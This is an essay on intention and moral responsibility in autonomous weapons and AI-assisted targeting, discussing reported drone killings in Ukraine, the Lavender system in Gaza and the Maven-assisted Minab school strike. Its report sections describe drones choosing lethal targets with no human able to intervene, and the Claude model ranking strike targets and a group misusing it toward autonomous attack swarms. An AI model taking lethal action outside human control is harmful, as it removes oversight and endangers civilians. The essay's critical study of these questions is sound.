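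FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that the objection misunderstands how intention enters the doctrine. He bases his reply on the distinction between an act type, such as bombing a munitions plant, and a token, which is one officer's performance of it on one occasion. This distinction lets a defender assess a plan without asking about the character of whoever carries it out. The Prime Minister need not ask about the commander's private feelings, but she could sensibly ask whether the raid would still go ahead if the civilians had left. If the commander would instead wait for them to come back, the plan depends on killing them.

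This is essentially the question that Ward and colleagues ask of machines. The answer may not settle whether a single raid is permissible if the Prime Minister already knows exactly what it will destroy, and Scanlon's objection is strongest in that case. But people who deploy an autonomous weapon approve a policy that will choose many targets they have not seen. The machine's aims determine which targets it chooses, so they matter to whether people may deploy it.

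### Aims without understanding

Ward and colleagues acknowledge that, under the behavioural test, any system that adapts when someone changes its surroundings can count as having intentions. A thermostat leaves the heating off if a stove has already warmed the room, so by this test it intended the room to be warm. They think such descriptions become more appropriate the better one can model a system as a rational agent. Dennett would probably agree, but someone who thinks that intention requires consciousness will not, since a system can pass the test without being conscious.

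Passing the test also does not show whether the aim is the system's own. A mercenary takes his targets from an employer, but he can ask himself whether the money is worth it and walk away. The machine in the example cannot question the 5 points it gets per building. A 4-point penalty for hitting the clinic affects its choice in the same way whether the points stand for patients or for fuel, so the machine could spare the clinic without having any idea that destroying it would be wrong.

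The machine's reward depends on the building and not on the people inside. If the analyst treats the clinic's collapse and the patients' deaths as separate variables, the machine intends the collapse but not the deaths, because it would have fired even if all the patients had survived. Double effect has a similar difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of closeness. Jonathan Bennett imagined a terror bomber who says he does not intend to kill civilians, because he needs them only to seem dead until the war is over and would be delighted if they then came back to life.

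Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that their own definition of intention can give different results depending on how a model represents the same events. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley into a man on a side track because his body will stop it before it reaches five others. She intends his death if the model combines it with the collision, but only the collision if the model separates the two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest combining them when the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

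That suggestion works for Bennett's bomber, who knows what bombs do to people, but not for a machine that cannot imagine anything about the patients because it has no concept of them. By this definition, the less a weapon represents about the people in a building, the fewer of their deaths it can intend. The weapon's lack of this concept does not excuse the officer who sends it out, because she knows that a clinic treats patients.

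## Reported autonomous drone killings in Ukraine

In the summer of 2026, news outlets reported two attacks in Ukraine in which drones seem to have chosen their own targets and killed people. Ukrainian drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers near the eastern city of Bakhmut. A Russian drone killed three civilians at a filling station in Zaporizhzhia, a south-eastern city near the front. As far as anyone knows, no person chose the individuals who died in either attack.

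An earlier claim of this kind concerned Libya. Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian report on the Bakhmut attack, cites a 2021 United Nations report that raised the possibility that a Turkish quadcopter, the Kargu-2, had operated autonomously there. Whether it did is disputed, and nobody confirmed that it had killed anyone.

### Ten drones near Bakhmut

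The Bakhmut story comes from Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who told it at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy. New Scientist and Ars Technica reported it, and Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* dates the first report to 10 June 2026.

By his account, the test took place about two years earlier, near Bakhmut and neighbouring Chasiv Yar. Ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 km in about ten minutes. In a mode called "Terminator", they then searched a set stretch of the front and attacked whatever their recognition software found. The operators had no link to the drones, saw no video and could not intervene. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

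Piloted drones then flew over to check the result, which Kokhanovskyy summed up as a couple of soldiers and one truck. 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* adds that nobody has released video of the attack or any other direct proof. This gap is serious because artillery and ordinary drones were constantly killing soldiers on that front, so bodies and a wrecked truck do not show what hit them without pictures of the same ground from just before the flight.

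Even the date of the test is vague. Kokhanovskyy said it took place during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but the best-known one around Bakhmut was in 2023, three years before he spoke. He also has a commercial interest, since he now works on drones that intercept other drones, and Ukrainian rules require a person to confirm their attacks too. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) sensibly presents the killings as the manufacturer's claim. The claim is plausible, but Kokhanovskyy is its only source.

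According to Glavcom, the test was not repeated because Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack. Danylo Polozhukhno, a major whose regiment had no part in the test, says his unit's drones can lock onto a target and steer themselves over the last few metres, but an operator always takes part. The policy may be changing. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of an investigation by The New York Times, mentions that Ukraine's armed forces are testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets, and that no one has reported deaths from those tests.

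### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

Far more is known about the second attack, although most of the evidence comes from Ukraine, a party to the war. On 6 July 2026 a Molniya, a small winged drone, flew towards a filling station, hit a building and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026), written before the third death was known, reported nine people injured, including an eight-year-old boy.

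Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators believed no human had guided the drone in its final approach. Meduza lists their grounds:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers in the drones, a civilian product that costs a few hundred dollars and can run image-recognition software.
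- The minicomputer was not encrypted. It held images of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that, according to the experts, showed what kinds of object it had learned to attack.

The first two points show that nobody was steering the drone, but not that it could choose a target. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without antennas might simply follow a programmed route. The case for target selection therefore depends mainly on the code, and the press relies on the Ukrainian experts who read it to say what it contained. Reporters saw and photographed the modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

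According to Rzeczpospolita, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, said that if the findings hold, the attack would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) omits this condition, as does the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

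Earlier reports make the findings more credible. Three days before the attack, Zakharchenko (2026) wrote in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya on a large scale in the region. Ukrainians had already found similar wreckage, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna. There is therefore good evidence that a drone without an operator killed three people, and its software was probably meant to pick the exact target.

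### What the launchers chose and what the software chose

Reports differ on how much the people who launched the drone had decided. The Insider reports that they directed it towards a specific filling station, and that the drone, which had learned to recognise propane tanks, selected its own target in the final part of its flight. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that they programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a filling station. Glavcom's *Російський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом убив трьох цивільних у Запоріжжі* says they launched it towards an area and left the choice of target to the AI, and Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* gives a similar account.

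Two Ukrainian experts quoted in Rzeczpospolita also seem to contradict each other. Colonel Serhii Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, says that machines are making the decision to strike. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist, calls the weapon a pre-programmed tool trained in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

Both men could be right. If people sent the drone to one station and had trained it to attack propane tanks, they had already decided that a tank at that station should blow up, and the software only had to choose which one. Someone who stresses that last step will say the machine chose, while someone who stresses the earlier steps will say people programmed it to hit the tanks. The important disagreement is whether people picked this station or only a larger area containing several. The terrain images suggest that someone had planned a course, which fits picking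 the station better, though a planned course can also lead to an area.

In every account, the drone did not reach a propane tank. It failed to fly around a building, and Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it crashed into a wall and that its wreckage killed the three civilians. The software did not mistake the civilians for tanks or otherwise select them as targets. A drone with no recognition software, flying a fixed route to the same station, could have hit the same wall and killed the same people. The attack is therefore better evidence about letting a machine fly the drone than about letting it choose the target. A pilot with a video link might have flown around the building, or turned away on seeing people beside it.

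### General and particular intention

In 1956 the American philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that a man who says he wants a sloop may want a particular boat, or he may just want to own one, in which case any sloop will do. Intentions to attack differ in the same way. Like the commander who ordered strikes on any radar in a box, someone who launches ten drones at whatever is in a field has a general intention. Nothing in her mind connects her to one man in the field rather than another.

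A general intention can be about some of the things that fit a description or all of them. The Zaporizhzhia launchers probably wanted the drone to hit a tank at the station, since one drone can hit only one. Kokhanovskyy described an intention to destroy everything the drones found. The difference matters when more than one thing fits the description. Destroying a second bridge is part of a commander's plan if she wants every bridge down, but if she needs only one down to stop a convoy, destroying the second doesn't further her plan, even though it fits the description she gave.

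On Kokhanovskyy's account, a soldier who died in the field near Bakhmut was the kind of target the drones were sent to find. His death fulfilled the launchers' general intention to kill soldiers, because he fitted the description as they meant it and died in the way they had planned. It was therefore neither a side effect of the mission nor an accident. Telling his family that nobody intended to kill him would be true only in the sense that nobody had him in mind. In the ordinary sense, the launchers killed him intentionally, much as Bratman's player intentionally hit a target without having specifically intended to hit that one.

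Whether someone who launches at "whatever is there" intends deaths depends on her reason for launching. If she wants the field clear so that infantry can cross it, an empty field would suit her, and she intends to kill only if someone is in the way. The Bakhmut flight, however, was a test of whether drones can find and kill soldiers, which cannot succeed in an empty field. Using the method of Ward and colleagues, one would ask whether the operators would still have launched had they known that the soldiers would die anyway, from shelling for instance. They would not have launched if they only wanted the field cleared, but they would have if they wanted to see the drones kill the soldiers and the drones could still get there first.

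### Whether anyone intended the Zaporizhzhia deaths

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths in Zaporizhzhia, and correctly observes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". But this does not show that the deaths were unintended. The Bakhmut operators selected no victim either, and they meant people to die. A terrorist who leaves a bomb in a crowded market also means people to die, without caring who dies. If nobody intended to kill Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii, it is because the category was propane tanks and not people.

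In one version, the launchers chose the station and the software was to choose a tank. The launchers then had a particular intention towards the station and a general one towards its tanks. The three deaths fulfilled neither intention. They were also not quite the side effect the launchers had reason to expect, because a drone hit a wall instead of blowing up a propane tank. But this does little to excuse the launchers, who had reason to expect that attacking a working filling station would kill people there. Similarly, an arsonist who expects smoke to kill the neighbours has little excuse if a falling beam kills them instead.

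If Castellanos-Jankiewicz is right that the launchers programmed the drone to destroy the tanks, the answer is the same, and the machine played an even smaller part. The same is true if the drone had no target recognition and was following a route. It would then have been a crude missile that missed, and few people would ask whether anyone was still responsible.

The claim that nobody intended the deaths looks strongest if the launchers chose only an area, because they might never have thought about this station or anyone near it. But they would still have chosen to have the drone look for propane tanks in a city, where many tanks are at stations where people fill their cars. They could have known that people are often at such stations, even without knowing which one the drone would find.

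UNN's *россияне с утра атакуют АЗС в Запорожье, есть пострадавшие* (2026) reported that Russian forces had been attacking the city's filling stations since that morning, and that one strike had injured three people. IRTAFAX's *рф атакувала інфраструктуру та АЗС у Запоріжжі, є жертви* mentions an eleven-year-old boy among the wounded. RegioNews places the fatal attack in the evening. By then anyone who read the local news could have known that there were people at the stations, so it is hard to plead ignorance.

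This assumes that the launchers wanted to destroy fuel. They may instead have wanted to frighten people away from filling stations, in which case deaths would have served their purpose. The test is whether an explosion at an empty station at three in the morning would have pleased them just as much. Attacks that continue through the day are only weak evidence that it would not, since a drone that steers by camera may need daylight. Ukrainian authorities opened a case for a war crime combined with intentional killing, though the law determines what a prosecutor would have to prove. Unless the station supplied the army, attacking it was wrong whether or not anyone was there.

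### Shells, mines, missiles and patrols

Commanders acted on general intentions long before autonomous drones existed. A commander may also use an older weapon without deciding who will die, but other factors then determine this.

| Means of attack | What people fix beforehand | What then determines who is hit | What can still spare someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery fire into an area | The place and the moment | Where the shells fall and who is standing there | Nothing, once the gun has fired |
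| Landmine | The place and the trigger | Who steps on it | Nothing, until someone clears it |
| Homing missile | The object | Guidance towards that object | On some types, a crew that can divert it |
| Human patrol | The area and the kind of enemy | The soldiers who meet someone | Their judgement |
| Autonomous drone | The area, the period and the target profile | A match between sensor and profile | Only the exclusions in its software |

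Artillery is the closest comparison with the Bakhmut test. A gunner who shells a field also intends to kill whoever is in it, but chance decides which of two men standing ten metres apart dies. Drones remove much of that chance because they turn towards anyone their software recognises. They could also do less harm than shells if the software can tell farmers from soldiers and spare the farmers. But a shell covers 5 km in well under a minute, while the quadcopters took about ten minutes, long enough for a group of medics to walk into the field.

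The drones near Bakhmut also resembled a minefield, except that they searched for people. A mine is set off by the victim's own step, and people who know where the mines are can keep away. A drone's target profile can be much more discriminating than a pressure plate, and its battery runs down within the hour, while a mine may kill a child twenty years later. These differences favour the drone if its profile is good, but if the profile is as wide as "everything", the drone's only advantage is its short life.

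A person usually chooses the specific object that a homing missile will hit. She picks out a vehicle, the missile locks on and follows it, and if it hits that vehicle, it carries out her intention. According to Meduza, until recently armies used machine vision on a large scale only in this way, after an operator had chosen the target. The Zaporizhzhia drone seems to have selected the object after launch. If the station had four identical tanks and any of them would do, this change makes almost no difference to what the launchers intended. It would make a large difference if the drone could choose between a tank behind a wall and one beside a queue of cars, because the launchers would have let the software make the choice that determined whether people died.

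The patrol differs most from the drones. An officer who tells soldiers to engage any enemy they meet has the same general intention as one who launches drones with that order. But when the soldiers find someone, they form their own intention towards that person and interpret the order according to its purpose. If the enemy has put its uniform on a captured comrade, they will not shoot him, even if the order covered anyone in that uniform. The officer never thought of this case and relied on the soldiers to deal with it. A drone is faster and spares her soldiers the danger, but it makes only the exceptions that somebody built into it beforehand.

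A patrol can also report what it saw and attacked. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when drones fly without a link, nobody can verify this, even afterwards. The Bakhmut case supports his argument, since the operators had to infer the result from what lay on the ground. The Zaporizhzhia case supports it only partly, because an unencrypted computer survived by luck and enemy investigators could read it.

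### The case for holding the launcher responsible

Someone who launches a drone at targets identified only by a general description can be responsible for every death that results, whatever theory of machines is true. People are responsible for killings that fulfil their intentions unless they have an excuse. The death of the soldier near Bakhmut fulfilled the launchers' intention, and not knowing his name is no excuse. If it were, people could escape blame for killing by not looking, and a man who fired into a dark room full of people would be less to blame than one who turned on the light first.

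The general result also consists only of the deaths of particular people. If two soldiers, Anton and Boris, died in the field, it would be odd to hold the operators who launched the drones responsible for killing two soldiers but not for Anton's death or Boris's. Those who tie responsibility to control, as in the replies to Sparrow, might still say that the operators controlled only the risk. But by Kokhanovskyy's account, the operators expected to kill everyone the drones found, not merely to risk killing someone.

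If the soldiers in the field were legitimate targets, though, perhaps no one should be blamed for their deaths. In that case, the operators' responsibility means that it was up to them to justify the decision to kill the soldiers.

For side effects, the argument has to rest on foresight, and it gets stronger as the number of drones grows. Suppose each drone has a 10% chance (an invented figure) of killing a bystander, independently of the others. Someone who launches one drone can reasonably hope that no bystander will die, but the chance of at least one such death rises to 65% with ten drones and 96% with thirty. She can then foresee that a bystander will probably die, even though she cannot predict which drone will do it or whom it will kill. Armies are moving towards larger numbers of drones. According to The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026), the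 American AI company Anthropic stopped a Russian group that was using its Claude model to try to develop a fully autonomous swarm of attack drones.

### When the profile takes in too much

The argument for responsibility depends on the victim being the sort of target the commander meant. Suppose she orders drones to attack enemy soldiers in a wood, and engineers trained the software on pictures of men in camouflage. A drone finds a forester in an old army jacket and kills him. He matched the profile but was not an enemy soldier, so his death does not fulfil her intention. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the software learns what a category looks like without being shown the actual target. It can therefore learn a category a little wider or narrower than the one in the order, and people may not notice until it attacks something the order did not cover.

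An order covering "everything in this field" can also include people the commander does not intend to kill, if the commander wrongly believes that only enemy soldiers are there. Similarly, a woman who is moving house might tell the removal men to throw out everything in the cellar, forgetting that her grandmother's letters are there. She loses the letters, though she intended only to clear the cellar and would have mentioned them if she had remembered. The removal men might have found the letters and telephoned her, but the drones near Bakhmut had no link through which anyone could have sent them an order to wait.

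So a general intention does not make a commander responsible for every match in the way she is responsible for killing the soldiers she was after. Some matches are failures of her plan, but she can still be to blame for them, as the woman alone is to blame for the letters. The commander knew that the drones could not ask her questions, so she had to think of the exceptions in advance. If she launched without asking what else in the wood looked like a soldier, she may be to blame for the forester's death, as a careless commander would be for the technician's. If she did ask, and the engineers had good reason to tell her that the drones would ignore foresters, perhaps nobody is to blame.

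A commander's later claim that she would have excluded the victim is poor evidence, because almost anyone would exclude a disaster in hindsight. Her actions before the launch and after the first mistake are better evidence. UNN's *Армия рф атаковала АЗС в Запорожье* (2026) reports that a Russian drone hit another filling station in Zaporizhzhia on 9 July, killing one person and injuring three. Whether or not that drone chose its own target, a commander who knew about the deaths on 6 July and approved the new attack could not claim that people at filling stations were an exception she had overlooked.

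Kokhanovskyy's description leaves even less room for such a claim. If everything in the area is to die, that includes medics, prisoners and soldiers with their hands up. He may have assumed that only fighting soldiers would be there, and the software may have had limits he did not mention. But a wider stated target makes it harder to say later that a victim fell outside it. A commander who thought of an exception during the ten-minute flight could not have acted on it, because she had no way to contact the drones.

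## Human approval of machine-selected targets in Gaza and Iran

Nobody could call off the drones near Bakhmut once they were in the air. In the wars in Gaza and Iran, armies have used decision-support systems, which let an officer refuse a target before anyone attacks it. But software supplied many of the targets, along with the grounds for attacking them.

### Lavender

The best-known example is Lavender, which Abraham (2024) described as an artificial intelligence system that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza for killing. His article appeared in the Israeli news outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. It relies on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, which +972 also shared with The Guardian (Fortune, 2024).

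According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned what known militants had in common, such as changing phones every few months, and looked for the same features in other people. Officers set the minimum score that made someone a target, and one source said they lowered it on days when targets ran short. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people.

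The army checked several hundred of the people on Lavender's lists by hand and found that Lavender was right in 90% of cases. The remaining 10% had only a loose connection with militants, or none. Some shared a name with a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. After this check, the army gave officers sweeping permission to adopt the lists.

One officer told Abraham he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. At that rate, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in just over five weeks of full-time work. Checking the target's sex catches a mistake only if the software has marked a woman, so a male teacher with a militant's name would pass. According to The Conversation, a related system called Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a marked man had gone home, often to his family. Abraham's sources said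 the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Its rules may well have required this, but officers under pressure may not have followed them. The military and Abraham's sources contradict each other more directly about whether the software scored people. The 10% error rate comes only from Abraham's sources, and the public cannot check it.

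### A thousand targets in a day

The United States used Palantir's Maven Smart System in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one screen. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude model, built into Maven, ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

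A thousand strikes in a day means one about every 86 seconds on average. War on the Rocks, an online journal on defence, concludes that this leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision, but each review can take much longer if staff work on many targets at once. If every target received two hours of review within the same 24 hours, about 83 targets would be under review at any moment, which a large headquarters might manage.

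The review also did not have to happen on the day of the strikes, because buildings do not move and analysts can study them months before a war. The average is therefore compatible with long reviews, reviews of a few seconds, or a mixture of the two.

*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials, gives better evidence of haste. People involved in an internal Pentagon review told Bloomberg that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in past conflicts, and that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes. This is only one stage of the process, because imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders traditionally examine a target too, and nobody has published how long they spent on each one.

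### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Some reports give a toll of at least 168, which another UN communication repeated in July without calling it final. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and by late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation.

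Officials involved in that investigation described a series of smaller failures to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and brightly painted walls. An American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the site as a Guard facility when staff fed the data into Maven, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day.

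U.S. Central Command, which carried out the attack, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

Maven therefore had some part in the process, but public reports leave its importance unclear. They do not establish:

- whether Claude or any other AI model gave the site a high rank, or merely handled it along with hundreds of others;
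- whether anyone looked at a recent picture before approving the strike;
- how long anyone spent on the decision;
- whether a slower process without Maven would have found the mistake.

Most accounts so far mainly blame human error. Former military officials quoted by Military Times in March said that people, not AI, were at fault because they had supplied old data. According to EconoTimes, David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

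But Bloomberg's sources also said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag stale information. That was a human error too, but staff could make it only because they had Maven. Even if people were to blame for the strike, the software may have changed what they thought they needed to check.

### What the approver intends

Suppose that an officer in Gaza sees a name, a photograph and a high score, checks that the person is male, and approves the strike. Unlike the people who launched the weapons near Bakhmut, who meant to kill soldiers but had no particular one in mind, this officer has a particular man in mind. He intends to have that man killed, in the sense that the strike would fail if it killed only a neighbour, but he has almost no reason of his own to think that the man is a militant.

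Whether an officer who approves a target intends to kill a militant depends on what he would do if he learned that the man was a teacher. If he would withdraw his approval, he was trying to kill a militant and made a mistake. Almost any officer would say he would withdraw it, and most would mean it. But, as Bratman observed, intentions prompt people to think about means, and someone who intends to kill only militants has to find out who the militants are. A man who says he eats only safe mushrooms, but never looks at what he has picked, probably just intends to eat mushrooms. Likewise, an officer who approves targets without checking them may intend to kill whoever is on the list.

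The officer may also just want to clear a queue. Ward and colleagues' test is whether he would still approve the entry if it were going to disappear from his screen anyway, for instance because it was a duplicate. If he would not, he seems to have wanted a shorter list. However, rejecting the man would also have shortened the list, so the queue explains why the officer decides quickly but not why he approves.

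The officer might approve the target because his superiors want more approvals, the sort of pressure Abraham's sources described. In that case, he would be just as content if the aircraft never took off. He foresees the man's death but does not aim at it, just as Anscombe's man at the pump foresees the poisoning without aiming at it. The more indifferent the officer is, the less he intends the death. That is surely no reason to think better of him, so his intention is a poor guide to what is wrong with the approval.

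In Minab, the people who approved the strike seem to have meant to destroy a particular building, which they took to be a Guard facility. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports the mission's finding that the United States also relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander there. If so, they may have meant to kill him by destroying the building. Neither account suggests that anyone aimed at the children, but the mission found that the United States knew of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object, which is worse than ignorance.

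### A colleague, a form and an order

Officers have always approved attacks on other people's word. If an analyst says that she has watched a man for a month and seen him plant bombs, her commander does not have to repeat the surveillance. The philosopher Richard Moran argues that someone who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth. The analyst has taken that responsibility, and she can also explain what she saw, admit what she is unsure about, or call if she hears that the aircraft are heading for the wrong house.

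A score of 87 comes with none of these things. The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular walks to tell the time, but he would not have betrayed their trust by sleeping in one day. An officer relies on a score in much the same way. This can be reasonable if he knows how often such scores are right for people like the man on his screen, but he cannot pass responsibility to the score.

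Human testimony also has faults. One Israeli officer told The Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a grieving soldier.

The 20-second approval is more like signing papers unread. In a scandal that broke in the United States in 2010, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage admitted signing as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, about one a minute, and swearing to facts he had not checked. He presumably did not want any family to lose its home by mistake, but courts relied on his signature because it was supposed to mean that he knew the facts. An officer's approval permits a strike, and it likewise assures everyone further down the chain that somebody has examined the target. If the officer has not looked, the approval still permits the strike, but the assurance is false.

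An officer cannot defend himself by saying he was following Lavender's orders, because software has no authority over him, even if the army treated its results as human decisions, as +972 Magazine (2024) reports. His superiors, however, had told officers that they could adopt the lists without thorough checks. If he has an excuse, it comes from that permission, and the people who gave it have to explain why they thought a list with a known error rate was good enough.

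### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without checking it enough. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns that this bias makes people trust targeting software too much. In 1999 Linda Skitka and colleagues distinguished two forms of it in a simulated flight task. People with a mostly reliable computer aid missed problems that the aid didn't report, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it. Staff risk the first mistake if they expect Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence, and officers who accept Lavender's targets risk the second.

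Experts also make these mistakes. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after showing them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating in 82% of cases when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced were correct in 80% of cases when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong.

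Training in the use of AI may not be enough either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors who had taken such training advice from a language model on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the others.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied a task closer to targeting. Volunteers in a simulated drone mission judged whether images showed enemies or civilians and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decisions in most cases and became less accurate.

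Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) gave an aircraft-identification task to 9,000 adults in nine countries. Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, while people with a little knowledge trusted it too much. This overtrust levelled off among people who knew more. None of these experiments studied officers approving real strikes. Officers might be more careful than volunteers because the decision is so grave, or less careful because of fatigue and pressure.

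Agreeing with a machine is not always a bias. If software is right nine times in ten and an officer working alone is right eight times in ten, he will make fewer mistakes by accepting everything it proposes. Human review improves on this only if the officer can recognise some of the machine's mistakes, which requires information that the machine misread or did not use. Otherwise he is like Wittgenstein's man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Comparing the Minab coordinates with the main database would have repeated the mistake, but a recent satellite photograph might have exposed it.

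### The military case for these systems

Supporters of decision-support systems argue that software could supply some of this missing information. According to *Controlling Command*, the basic military case is that AI offers speed, precision and scale, and should complement human judgement. Modern armies collect far more images and intercepted messages than analysts can review. An army that finds missile launchers sooner can destroy them before they fire, which may save its own soldiers and civilians.

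War on the Rocks goes further and suggests that a second AI system could search for legal, ethical and strategic objections to a proposed target while officers prepare the strike. After Minab, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies. Someone familiar with this work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. A program that compared old and new images might well have detected a football pitch on the supposed naval base.

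This is probably the best argument for such systems, and it gives reason to doubt that removing software would make targeting safe, since the old record was wrong before Maven received it. But the new functions help only if officers use the time they save for checking. If they use it to attack more targets, total mistakes can rise even as the error rate falls. For example, an army hits 10 wrong sites if it attacks 100 with a 10% error rate, but 50 if it attacks 1,000 with a 5% error rate.

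Military Times reports that Maven can correctly identify objects only about 60% of the time. That figure does little to explain the error at Minab, where the record mislabeled a building that was easy to see. War on the Rocks adds that the software may determine which options a commander sees, so she can reject a bad proposal without learning that a better one existed.

### Culpable ignorance

Those who approved the Minab strike may not have known that they were attacking a school, but ignorance excuses them only if they were not to blame for it. The philosopher Holly Smith gave the example of a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen. The doctor means well, but he is at fault for having failed to read a medical journal that would have warned him of the danger.

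Different people were responsible for several earlier failures in the Minab case. Someone left the analyst's notes outside the main database, leaders cut the team that might have looked at the site, and planners apparently did not find out what the building had become. The person who finally approved the strike may not have known about any of this.

Gideon Rosen thinks people are to blame for acting in ignorance only if the ignorance goes back to a moment when they knew they were doing wrong, for instance by skipping a check they knew they ought to make. On this view, the Lavender officers are easier to blame than the Central Command staff. The officers told Abraham that they often served as a rubber stamp, and the army knew about the 10% error rate. Someone who approved 50 targets at that error rate, which would take 17 minutes at 20 seconds each, could expect five mistakes and had only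 about a 0.5% chance of making none. Like someone who launches thirty drones, he could foresee that innocent people would die without knowing which ones.

Staff who sincerely believed that Maven would flag old intelligence are a harder case, because it may never have occurred to them to check for themselves. Rosen would excuse them unless they had dismissed a doubt. William FitzPatrick, who also defended double effect, replies that ignorance can also be blameworthy if it comes from laziness, arrogance or indifference, even if the person never noticed there was a question to ask. This seems the better standard for people who plan bombings, because anyone about to destroy a building should wonder what it is used for now.

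The staff might still have a good excuse, depending on why they believed that Maven checked the age of its data. If a trainer had told them so, much of the blame would fall on the trainer. If they simply assumed it, they should have asked. Bloomberg's sources said it was not clear why the staff expected this.

### Responsibility, or only blame

Armed forces usually defend decision-support systems by pointing to the person who approves the targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. This answers part of Sparrow's worry, because an approver can usually stop a particular strike by refusing it, whereas the commander in his example did not control whether her aircraft bombed the surrendering column.

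The person approving a target may have no way of knowing that he should refuse. Several witnesses made this point in September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the United States Congress. Military Times reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". In her view, the person often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the system. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that speed also makes it hard to find out later whether anyone exercised judgement.

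The hearing opened with an example from Iraq. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, met two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's eyes and told his soldiers not to shoot. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Someone deciding on a strike from a screen, with a report of two armed men in a car, would have seen good reason to approve it.

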